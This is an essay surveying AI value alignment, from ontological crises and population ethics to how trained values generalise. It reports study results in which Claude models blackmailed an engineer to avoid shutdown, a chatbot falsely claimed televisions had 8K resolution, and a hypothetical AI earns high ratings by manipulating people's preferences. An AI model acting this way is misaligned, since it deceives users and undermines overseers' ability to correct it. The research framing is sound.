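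Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes this problem for machines. An *ontology* is an agent's model of what exists. Suppose an agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal is now undefined, and it cannot plan until it has translated the goal into the new model. Physicists did find a place for temperature in quantum theory, so a goal that seems to no longer refer to anything may only need someone to work out the translation.

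De Blanc tried to automate the translation in a very small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program looked for a pair of maps between the two models such that each model could stand in for the other, predicting the same movements and the same sights as closely as possible. Each new position then gets the average value of the old positions that correspond to it:

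New value of position *j* = Σ φ(i | j) × (old value of position *i*), with the sum running over the old positions.

Here φ(i | j) is the probability that new position *j* corresponds to old position *i*. In the program's best result, the two right-hand ends matched, and the new middle (third) position was split almost evenly between the old second and third positions. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been the old third position, the same map would have given the new third position a value of about 0.5 and the new fourth position a value of 1. The agent would then have gone to the fourth, though it is less clear that anyone would have wanted this.

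De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It has a deeper limit when applied to values, because the maps depend only on how the two models behave. They can show that an upload plays the same part in events as the person it came from, but people may accept this and still deny that the upload is human.

To avoid the problem, De Blanc considered defining a goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when its model changes. He rejected this because we care about the outside world, and because the agent might learn to manipulate the signal.

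### Whether people extend their values well

People's picture of the world has changed many times, and Armstrong thinks they have shown some skill at carrying their values across those changes. In the AXRP interview he says that "all men are created equal" led fairly directly to votes for women, a result its writers did not intend. He also points to equality before the law. Our feelings about fairness conflict and change with how a story is told, yet people drew a workable principle from some of them and set the rest aside.

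He does not think there was a finished principle for people to discover. He therefore holds that no theory guarantees or rules out that values can be extended to a very different world, and he wants experiments.

Human rights have been fairly easy to extend, partly because we have been lucky that almost everything alive is clearly human or clearly not. Some of the fiercest disputes concern unclear cases such as embryos. Armstrong suggests that human rights would be much more complicated if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, since they might not value some things that we do. Genetically edited descendants and uploaded minds would create the same complication, so the historical successes he cites are weaker evidence about the settlement than they seem.

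A more damaging objection is that people relabel whatever values survived as their true ones. Armstrong himself has made this point, using the example of contraception. Sex and having children used to go together. Once people could separate them, many kept having sex but had fewer children, and most people now see nothing wrong with that. A survey beforehand would have had mixed results, and some people still object. If the two had been separated in a different way, later generations might have been just as sure that their values were the true ones. Armstrong accepts much of this objection, and he doubts that the human way of extending values would work all the way up to superintelligent AI.

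The objection shows that later approval is poor evidence that an extension was good, but some extensions are still better justified than others. A supporter of votes for women could start from a premise that opponents already accepted and ask what difference between men and women justified the exception. That argument had force before the change as well as after it. With contraception, a new technology caused much of the change. An argument for counting uploads as human beings should persuade at least some people who have not been uploaded.

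### What an AI system could do with a splintered value

In Armstrong's proposal, the system first generates several extensions of its goal, then either asks people which one they meant or acts cautiously across all of them. He and his colleagues tested the first stage on pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling face had the word "happy" written on it and every other face had "sad". The system then received unlabelled pictures in which the words and faces did not match. Its task was to produce both candidate goals, one about faces and one about words.

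The unlabelled pictures matter because any image contains hundreds of features that could be the intended one. New data show which of these features no longer occur together, and so which extensions of the concept are worth considering. An adviser has no such data about a society that does not exist yet.

For the second stage, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the candidate values. Suppose the settlement must divide 100 units of power between the habitat and the computers, and one unit supports ten times as many minds on a computer as in a body. Counting every mind equally would give the computers everything. If *h* is the habitat's share and *c* is the computers' share, the cautious rule maximises log(h) + log(10c). This equals log(h) + log(c) + log(10), and log(10) doesn't depend on the split, so the best split is 50 units each. Neither group loses everything, because the logarithm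 falls without limit as a share approaches zero.

The rule needs a list of candidates, and the list affects the answer. If a third candidate also favoured the computers, their share would rise to two thirds. Filan pointed out that the rule fails when one candidate is the exact reverse of another. Armstrong agrees, and calls the rule a placeholder for something better. He also mentions the simpler option of not creating cases that the concept doesn't fit. For the settlement ships, that might mean a charter that forbids copying minds.

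### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

Early experiments showed that a system can easily learn the wrong one of several features that appear together in its training examples. The CoinRun player that ran past the coin is one case. Another program seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but was detecting the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat them. Those systems' only information about their goals came from the training examples. Current language models are trained on a great deal of text about medicine and ethics, so researchers now ask whether a model that understands a value will act on it in unfamiliar situations.

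The developer Anthropic found in 2025 that its Claude models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training this behavior out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. It measures how often the model took a harmful action in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of training text are in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

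| Extra training | Training text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to do harm in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons for refusing | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the last row, the model advised a person who was tempted to break a rule in the training conversations, while in the tests the model itself was tempted and could act. The training still carried over to the tests, with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the best version of the direct approach. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader set of automated tests, where direct training on similar dilemmas had not helped.

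The quality of the advice mattered. In the final step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When the researchers left out that step, the rate of harmful actions rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

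Training a model on dilemmas similar to those in a test could hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching reasons can work better than showing good behaviour alone, but they do not fully understand why, and their tests cover a limited set of failures.

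Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which show that some training carries over on some tests, but nobody should assume without checking that training in a new value will carry over too.

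Predicting what will carry over is also difficult. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one at a time, and measured the effect on 66 values. A score of 0.5 meant training on one value had fixed half the cases in which the model had gone against another. A score of −1 meant the model no longer followed the other value at all.

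The researchers then tried to predict these scores. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the model's internal activity while it applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a practical maximum of 0.89. An overseer who writes "protect human beings" into a system's instructions therefore can't rely on the wording to predict which of the system's other values will shift.

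How far a situation is from a model's training may also matter. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used the model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the training examples. In all twelve settings, the bad behaviour was weaker on more distant questions. If good behaviour fades in the same way, which that experiment did not test, it would be unreliable in a situation as unfamiliar as a civilisation of uploads.

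All of these tests stay close to the present. They change the model's role, the format or the topic, but the situations still involve ordinary people, companies and computers, and concepts such as blackmail keep their usual meaning. Even in these situations, test results are an uncertain guide to real use. OpenAI found that some models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. *How we measure alignment* describes OpenAI's tests as proxies and calls their bearing on unfamiliar situations a central research question.

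Answers to a test that takes place in the changed civilisation would also be hard to mark. Kutasov and colleagues could count harmful actions because people agree that blackmailing an engineer is wrong, but people don't agree on whether to save five million bodies or 990 million copies. But researchers could already test whether a model notices that "human being" could cover several different groups, describes the options fairly and asks before acting on one.

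## Why values that agree today conflict in unfamiliar conditions

Even if the government agrees on which inhabitants of the settlement count as human beings, its values may still conflict. Respect for freedom might favour letting settlers copy themselves as often as they like, while fairness to everyone else might favour a limit. Values are *contradictory* when the same person or group holds them and they imply opposite judgments about the same situation. Most of us probably have contradictory values but seldom notice, because ordinary life rarely puts us in situations where they conflict.

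### Why the conflicts stay hidden

Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only conscious experience counts, preference theorists think what counts is getting what you want, and objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) observe in *No Easy Eutopia* that all three groups would give much the same advice today, because money, education and health usually help people on every account. A civilisation that could design new minds would end this agreement. It could fill a planet with beings that feel constant bliss but have no knowledge or friends. A hedonist might consider that planet close to ideal, while an objective-list theorist might find almost nothing of value there.

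In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) explains the pattern with statistics. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, yet the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Happiness seems to work the same way. Scandinavian countries come top when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask about meaning.

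Like "human being", the word "happy" can mean different things to people who agree about most familiar cases. Alexander imagines one person who means satisfaction with life by it and another who means positive emotion. They might give the same answer to 99.9% of questions about happiness and still disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

Alexander thinks morality works in the same way. A utilitarian, a religious believer and someone who lives by strict rules all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Alexander compares their moralities to train lines that share a track through several stations and then go to opposite ends of the map. The same conflict also occurs within one person. Someone who tries to follow all of these moralities at once will find every outcome they lead to repugnant once they diverge in unfamiliar situations.

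*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that positive emotion and meaning conflict everywhere, not only at the extremes, since the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle towards an important goal. That may well be right about those two values. But a conflict people face all the time is less worrying than a hidden one, because people who have chosen between a demanding career and an easy one have some practice at that trade-off, but none at choosing between bliss and knowledge for a whole planet.

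### What optimisation adds

New options make it possible for values to conflict, and conflict becomes likely under strong optimisation. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become a poor guide once people aim at it. In its mild form, the option with the highest score is a little less good than its score suggests. If the correlation between arm strength and grip strength is 0.9, someone 4 standard deviations above average in arm strength will on average be 3.6 above average in grip strength, which is still very strong.

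The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant separates this from *extremal* Goodhart effects, where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal breaks down at extreme values. Alexander suspects that morality shows the extremal effect. Turning all the matter in the universe into nervous tissue that feels euphoria might be the best outcome for one sort of utilitarian, but a religious believer would consider it an abomination rather than the second-best outcome.

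Searching for the best option can lead to cases where values conflict. Suppose an adviser compares designs for a settlement and picks the one with the most pleasure. In 999 designs out of 1,000, pleasure and autonomy rise together. In the remaining one, machines stimulate the settlers' brains all day, which gives the most pleasure of any design and almost no autonomy. An adviser that picks a design at random has a 0.1% chance of choosing brain stimulation. If it examines 10 random designs and picks the one with the most pleasure, the chance is about 1%. With 1,000 designs it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99%. The chance rises because the adviser gets better at finding the design with the most pleasure, even though its values stay the same.

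### Counting the conflicts

Suppose a person has eight values, which form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs. If 5% of the pairs conflict in familiar life and 40% conflict in a space settlement (both percentages are made up), we should expect about one conflict in familiar life and about 11 in the settlement.

Each conflict between two values can be settled in favour of either one, so 11 conflicts can be settled in 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways. If two people each settled their conflicts by tossing coins, they would agree on a single conflict half the time and on all 11 once in 2,048 times.

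This arithmetic treats each pair as either in conflict or not, although real conflicts vary in size and depend on the choice being made. It also leaves out compromises. Adding one halfway option to each of the 11 conflicts would raise the number of combinations to 177,147.

The count also wrongly treats each decision as independent of the others. With only eight values, any set of 11 conflicts must contain at least one loop, such as pleasure against autonomy, autonomy against fairness, and fairness against pleasure. Someone who prefers the first value in each of those three pairs cannot rank the three values consistently. Some of the 2,048 combinations are therefore inconsistent. Even after these corrections, the number of possible results grows much faster than the number of conflicts.

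### Four conflicts in a space settlement

**Population size and average welfare.** A planet might support 10 billion people with excellent lives or a trillion people with lives barely worth living. On a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it, an excellent life scores 90 and a life barely worth living scores 2.

| What to maximise | 10 billion people at 90 | 1 trillion people at 2 | Better settlement |
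|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 900 billion | 2,000 billion | Larger |
| Average welfare | 90 | 2 | Smaller |
| Total welfare above a critical level of 5 | 850 billion | −3,000 billion | Smaller |
| Average welfare × square root of population | 9 million | 2 million | Smaller |

On the critical-level view, the larger settlement is worse than an empty planet, even though everyone in it has a life worth living. People rarely have to choose between these views when judging present-day policies. For example, a cure for a painful disease raises both total and average wellbeing.

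**Copied minds and votes.** "One person, one vote" is fair partly because nobody can produce adult voters overnight. In a town of 10,000 voters, a candidate who could copy her own mind could guarantee a win by making 10,000 copies, if each copy could vote. The settlement from the previous section has five million biological people and ten million uploaded people who each run as 100 copies. Uploads would have 99.5% of the votes if every running mind had one, and 67% if every distinct person did.

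Refusing votes to copies can also do harm, since it leaves beings that may think and feel as we do under the rule of others. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that if people own digital beings like any other software, the lives of those beings may go much worse than they could have. They also write that if digital beings get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they will soon control society, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks human values have a special importance.

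On Earth, someone who loves wild nature and someone who wants animals to suffer less can both campaign to save a forest. On a newly terraformed planet (one that people have made habitable), they might disagree about whether to introduce predators and parasites. Even a forest without them would contain many early deaths. If a pair of frogs lays 2,000 eggs over its lifetime and the population stays stable, about 1,998 of the offspring die before they can replace their parents. The nature lover might accept those deaths as part of nature, while the person concerned with suffering might prefer a garden with no animals. Others would leave the planet alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some environmentalists might want to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature preserve, which looks like an enormous waste to anyone who prefers flourishing lives to barren rock.

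People on Earth often want local communities to govern themselves and also want a wider authority to protect everyone's basic rights. The two can coexist because a distant court can answer an appeal in time. This would still work for Mars, since a signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. But a settlement 100 light years away would wait two centuries for an answer to its appeal, by which time everyone involved might be dead.

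If a distant settlement votes to enslave its digital minds, Earth cannot intervene in time. The founders could send machines with the power to overrule the settlers, which would protect the victims but limit self-rule. Or they could trust the settlers and accept that some settlements will do terrible things. The greater the distance, the fewer small measures there are that both protect victims and respect self-rule.

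### An impossibility theorem

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that more careful thought would reconcile even the views about population. In the table above, maximising total welfare favours a trillion barely good lives over ten billion excellent ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the general form of this result the *Repugnant Conclusion*: for any population of people with very good lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

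Many theorists have looked for a view that avoids it without implying something just as bad. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) proves that no ranking of populations meets all five of the following conditions. The last condition appears here in a slightly stronger form, which the proof turned out to need.

1. *Egalitarian Dominance.* Take two populations of the same size. If everyone in one of them is equally well off, and better off than anyone in the other, the equal population is better.
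2. *General Non-Extreme Priority.* Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can make up for leaving one other person slightly worse off.
3. *Non-Elitism.* Rather than have one person at the top and enough others far below, it is at least as good to have all of them just below the top.
4. *Weak Non-Sadism.* Some group of people with bad lives is such that adding any number of people with good lives is at least as good as adding that group.
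5. *Weak Quality Addition.* Some number of terrible lives is such that, whatever population already exists, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

Each condition looks modest, but familiar views violate at least one. Adding up total welfare violates the fifth. Ten billion excellent lives at 90 each total 900 billion. A billion terrible lives at −100 each and a trillion barely good lives at 2 each total 1,900 billion, so this view ranks the second population higher. If there were more terrible lives, enough additional barely good ones could always make up for them.

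The critical-level view in the table breaks the fourth. It scores one terrible life at −105 and 36 barely good lives at −108, so adding the person in agony would be better. For any number of terrible lives, a large enough number of barely good lives scores worse.

The proof uses the second and third conditions many times. Each use makes someone only slightly worse off in return for a large gain to others. Enough of these small steps lead from an excellent life to a terrible one, and the ranking becomes contradictory. Thornley explains in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* that the proof requires any two levels of welfare to be connected by a finite number of slight steps, which one can reasonably doubt.

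He illustrates the doubt with a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a soul in heaven chooses between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster that feels mild pleasure for as long as the soul likes. Many people think each extra day improves the oyster's life a little, but no number of days makes it as good as Haydn's. On a *lexical* view, goods such as love and autonomy come first, and mild pleasures only break ties. Such a view satisfies all five conditions.

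Thornley then blocks this way of avoiding the impossibility. Real actions never have a single certain result, so he rewrites the conditions to be about risk. Roughly, they now require that large enough gains for others can make up for slightly raising one person's *risk* of a loss. Even someone who would choose to be Haydn would find that hard to reject, and the impossibility returns under the new conditions.

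One can still reject a condition. The philosopher Simon Knutsson denies that population ethics lacks a satisfactory theory, and points out that people disagree about whether one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering. In the 2021 statement *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary*, 29 scholars argued that a good theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion. According to a summary of the statement, some of them think the conclusion is true and others think it doesn't make sense. Accepting the conclusion does not avoid Arrhenius's theorem, however, because his fifth condition allows it and concerns only trades in which some people have terrible lives.

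The theorem means that however an AI adviser scores populations of different sizes, its scores will sometimes lead it to recommend something most people find unacceptable. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment (2019)* applies such results to machines and says in its subtitle that a highly capable AI system should not have a utility function.

### Settling contradictions one at a time

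In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong criticises having an overseer settle each conflict between values as it comes up, without a theory. He is discussing a scheme of Paul Christiano's in which a person works with many copies of an AI assistant, developers train a stronger assistant to do what the whole team did, and the process repeats. The person will meet contradictions among their own values, and Armstrong argues that the choices they make to resolve them will be close to random, so that "whole swaths of human value may fall by the wayside". For example, a religious fanatic might not endorse doubt, or someone might forget at the key moment that they cared about something.

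The earlier count shows how this could happen without anyone deciding that a value doesn't matter. With 11 conflicts among eight values, each value is in about three of them. If coin tosses settle the conflicts, a value in exactly three has a 1 in 8 chance of losing all of them. With eight values in that position, we should expect about one to lose every conflict it is in.

An obvious reply is that people have always lived with inconsistent values. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, a defender of the scheme did not see why inconsistency in particular was a problem. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) give more detailed reasons to worry less. They argue that, given the facts about climate change, every plausible view of population ethics may recommend the same policy. They also show that weaker, bounded versions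 of the standard conditions are compatible with each other, and a government may need only those.

This reply is convincing for climate policy but much less so for the settlement ships. Ordinary inconsistency does limited damage because people make many small choices. A parent who puts work before family this month can do the opposite next month, and the neighbours may strike a different balance, so the value that lost out can still be reconsidered. A charter that nobody can change imposes one month's answer on everyone. A bounded set of conditions also helps only while the choices stay within it.

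Commenters on Alexander's post suggest two ways to be careful. One is to refuse the extreme choice and extend familiar morality slowly to unfamiliar situations. The other is to score each option by every value system, put the scores on a common scale, and choose the option whose lowest score is highest.

Choosing the common scale is difficult, as an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill shows. They compare a safe plan, with a 90% chance of a pleasant but modest utopia, against an ambitious plan with a 70% chance of a near-ideal future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They average the verdicts of three utilitarian views. If each view scores extinction at 0 and the best achievable future at 1, the safe plan scores much higher and the ambitious plan scores far below extinction. If they instead align the views by matching judgements that pairs of them share, the ambitious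 plan scores much higher than the safe one. Both methods give the three views equal credence, so the difference comes entirely from the scale.

### How much a small error could cost

How much we should worry about neglecting a value depends on how much the future would lose without it. *No Easy Eutopia*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives the main argument that this loss could be huge. It calls a future *mostly great* if that future has at least half the value of the best one humanity could realistically achieve. The paper defines amounts of value using gambles, so one future is twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better future and extinction is as good as getting the worse one for certain.

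Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free, with no war and very little animal suffering. Most of us would much rather have this for certain than take a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. They share this intuition but conclude that it is mistaken.

One argument is that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If five factors each score 0.9, their product is 0.59. If one of them drops to 0.1, the average falls only to 0.74, but the product falls to 0.07. A galaxy of happy, free but identical people might be such a case, because they lack diversity.

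Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each taking a random value between 0 and 1. The average is about 0.03. Only one future in a thousand scores above 0.48, and fewer than 2% score above 0.24. These low scores result from multiplying the factors. Anyone who thinks a lack of diversity removes a fixed amount of value, however good everything else is, should add the factors instead, in which case one mistake removes at most a fifth of the possible total.

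The other argument covers views that differ in how value grows with resources. On a view where doubling the resources can double the value, a perfect society across the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To achieve most of what is possible, a society would have to reach most of those galaxies and use their resources in close to the best possible way.

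Putting an upper limit on value helps less than one might expect. If good and bad things have separate limits and count equally, a civilisation spanning many galaxies would fail to be mostly great if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources, about one star system's worth, went to bad things. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit makes a great future much easier to reach. But then a million galaxies of misery would cancel out a million galaxies of joy, and adding one happy planet could turn a worthless future into a great one.

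The researcher Carl Shulman accepts much of this but questions what follows from it. Commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse (username finm), he argues that if many factors must all go right, fixing one of them still leaves a failure. Even a tenfold improvement, from a ten-billionth of the possible value to a billionth, would hardly matter. He would rather protect the futures in which people are already likely to get most things right. MacAskill replies that this is true with 100 factors but perhaps not with five.

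The result also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might be more likely to get population ethics right. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the average value would be one sixth, about five times the average for independent factors. Moorhouse notes that linking the factors can greatly improve the expected future without improving the average score of any one of them.

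A reader in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) asks why anyone should aim at such a narrow target, when society might do better to keep improving from where it is and settle for a very good future it can reach. Moorhouse is sympathetic, and hopes that both approaches mostly lead to the same actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. He also warns that a low score doesn't imply a bleak future. A world with a hundred-thousandth of the possible value could still be far better than ours, and its people's happiness would be real. The scores measure how much value a mistake would lose compared with the best alternative, and someone who cares mainly about avoiding misery may reasonably use a different measure.

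### How people and AI models handle the trade-offs

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested what the public thinks about some of these conflicts. In nine experiments, 5,776 participants judged imaginary populations that differed in size and happiness. On average, participants thought it took more than one happy person to make up for one unhappy person. They thought it was good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones.

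Participants also wanted both a higher total and a higher average, but these preferences can conflict. If everyone in a world has a welfare of −100, adding people at −80 raises the average but also increases the total amount of suffering. Participants tended to prefer adding them. When the researchers prompted people to reflect, their preference for the population with the better total grew stronger. So the same people can give different answers depending on how long they think, as one would expect if they hold both values and have never had to rank them.

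The experiments did little to test how firmly people held those answers. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, an expert reviewer suggests asking whether people keep their preferences when a third population becomes available or when they learn that their view leads to something like the Repugnant Conclusion.

AI developers face a practical version of this problem when they write down how a model should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for conflicts between values. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. AI models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely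 halve its IT costs.

Twelve leading models answered the requests, and an AI grader scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. Out of about 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000. The value that models tended to put first varied by company: ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini models, and efficiency for OpenAI's models and Grok.

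Models from different companies may disagree only because their developers want different things. Comparing models that have the same instructions is a better test of contradictory values. Zhang and colleagues asked three AI judges whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. The table shows the majority verdict on 1,000 requests of each kind, and an answer fails if the judges found it non-compliant or unclear.

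| Requests | All five models comply | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random trade-offs | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five models try different answers and all of them fail, the instructions may be at fault. In some cases, a user asked for information that had legitimate research uses but could also be dangerous, so a model broke the safety rules if it helped and the rule to assume that users mean well if it refused. In other cases, the models made the same mistake, so the failure rate does not measure contradictions exactly. The figures also do not measure how often values conflict in everyday use, because the researchers built every request to cause a conflict.

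Agreement among the judges was also low, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, one parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. Under the same written rules, OpenAI's o3 approved an answer that supplied the course because everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected that answer because leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate.

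## Who should judge, and when

The AI judges that disagreed about the home-school science course at least had the same written rules. A government deciding whether to launch the settlement ships has no agreed rules, so the verdict may depend on who gives it. People can judge the launch beforehand from a forecast of its results (*foresight evaluation*). The settlers and their descendants can judge it after living with those results (*hindsight evaluation*). Or everyone can try to work out what people would approve of after much more information and thought (*endorsement on reflection*).

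For most decisions, it hardly matters which of these judges we ask. Someone who buys a pair of shoes wants comfortable feet before buying them, while wearing them and after any amount of reflection. The judges disagree when an action changes what people want, and moving from human bodies to computers would probably change people's wants a great deal.

### People before the action

People who judge an action beforehand are the ones who have to choose whether to take it, and the action can't yet have changed their values. But they may not understand what they are choosing.

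L. A. Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) illustrates this with an offer from Dracula. He appears at midnight and gives you only a few moments to decide whether to become a vampire, and the choice is permanent. The vampires you have met all recommend it, including a friend who used to find the idea of drinking blood disgusting and now says you have to become a vampire to understand why it is good.

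Paul calls this a *transformative experience*, which changes a person in two ways. It teaches them what something is like, which they couldn't have learned without the experience, and it changes a core preference. Her main real-life example is having a child, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* adds falling in love for the first time. Someone deciding whether to have a first child can't properly imagine life as a parent, so they have no score for that outcome to put into the expected-value formula. Once they are a parent, they will also score the outcomes differently.

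Advice from people who have already changed is hard to evaluate. The vampires may have discovered something valuable, or the bite may have altered their desires so that they would recommend being a vampire whatever it was like. If a million uploaded people told the government that life on a computer was wonderful, the same two explanations would be possible.

*Expecting the Unexpected* replies that new experiences resemble familiar ones, so people often know enough to estimate rationally how desirable they would be. That seems right about parenthood, since many people have looked after a younger relative. The argument is less helpful for judging life as one of a hundred copies. And even people who know more about an experience still have to decide whether to judge it by the preferences they have now or the ones they will have later.

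Judging beforehand can also bind people who later disagree. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a man, Fernando, who can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. The ships' charter raises the same problem, except that it binds people other than those who signed it.

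### People who live with the results

People who judge an action after living with its results don't have to forecast them. An experiment on shopping advice shows how much this can matter. Developers often train chatbots on ratings of their answers, and *RLHS* compares two ways of collecting those ratings. One chatbot learned from ratings given straight after a conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated purchase and its result. An AI model played the customers during training. Then 200 real people, half using each chatbot, shopped for products with particular features, such as a television with 8K resolution.

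| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. Training on immediate ratings had led the first chatbot to raise customers' hopes. In one test, a chatbot trained this way said that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of those on offer did. The other method also improved results on general tests of whether a model makes things up, raising the average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it slightly, to 0.43.

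These results count against foresight evaluation as companies usually practise it. But each shopper had a fixed requirement and learned from the outcome only whether they had met it. Hindsight corrected the shoppers' false beliefs, and the experiment did not test what happens when outcomes change people's preferences. In training, the raters learned about outcomes that nobody had lived through, which is closer to very well-informed foresight than to asking the settlers' descendants.

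*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) looks at cases where the preferences do change. Governments sometimes "nudge" people, steering their choices without removing any options, for instance by listing healthy food first on a menu. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would afterwards judge themselves better off. Suppose a government nudges a man who prefers a childless life into adopting a child. He bonds with the child and is glad he adopted. The nudge passes the test, even though it led him into a life he didn't want and then changed his preferences.

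Pettigrew also describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around age 40, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She will probably love whichever child she has too much to wish for a different one, so if she becomes pregnant now, she will probably be glad she did. But that future gladness is plainly a bad reason not to wait.

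Hindsight may not even give a stable answer, because the answer can depend on which choice was made. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, has an idea for a novel that meets her current literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would then think the book poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had.

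Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. As Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains it, the chooser should use their present beliefs about what will happen, but score the outcomes by a weighted average of all the selves' scores. One could try the same method on a whole society. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people today score a digital society at −50, its members would score it at 100, and everyone scores waiting at 40. If the members' scores have weight *w*, the digital society is worth

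(1 − w) × (−50) + w × 100 = 150w − 50,

which is more than 40 if *w* is above 0.6. Everything now depends on the weight, and the second half of Pettigrew's book is about how to set it. Averaging also still rewards actions that alter people. If the launch produced settlers who scored their society at 1,000, a weight of 0.09 would be enough to justify it. A common scale with a fixed maximum would limit this, but people would have to agree on how to fit such different minds onto it.

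### Why hindsight rewards changing the judges

An AI system that searches for highly rated outcomes could make this problem much worse. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine that you watch a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips. Five years later you decide that paperclips are great, and you spend your time making them. Looking back, you can't find anything wrong with how you reached this view. An AI system that judges actions by what you think at the end would rate showing you the advertisement as an excellent action.

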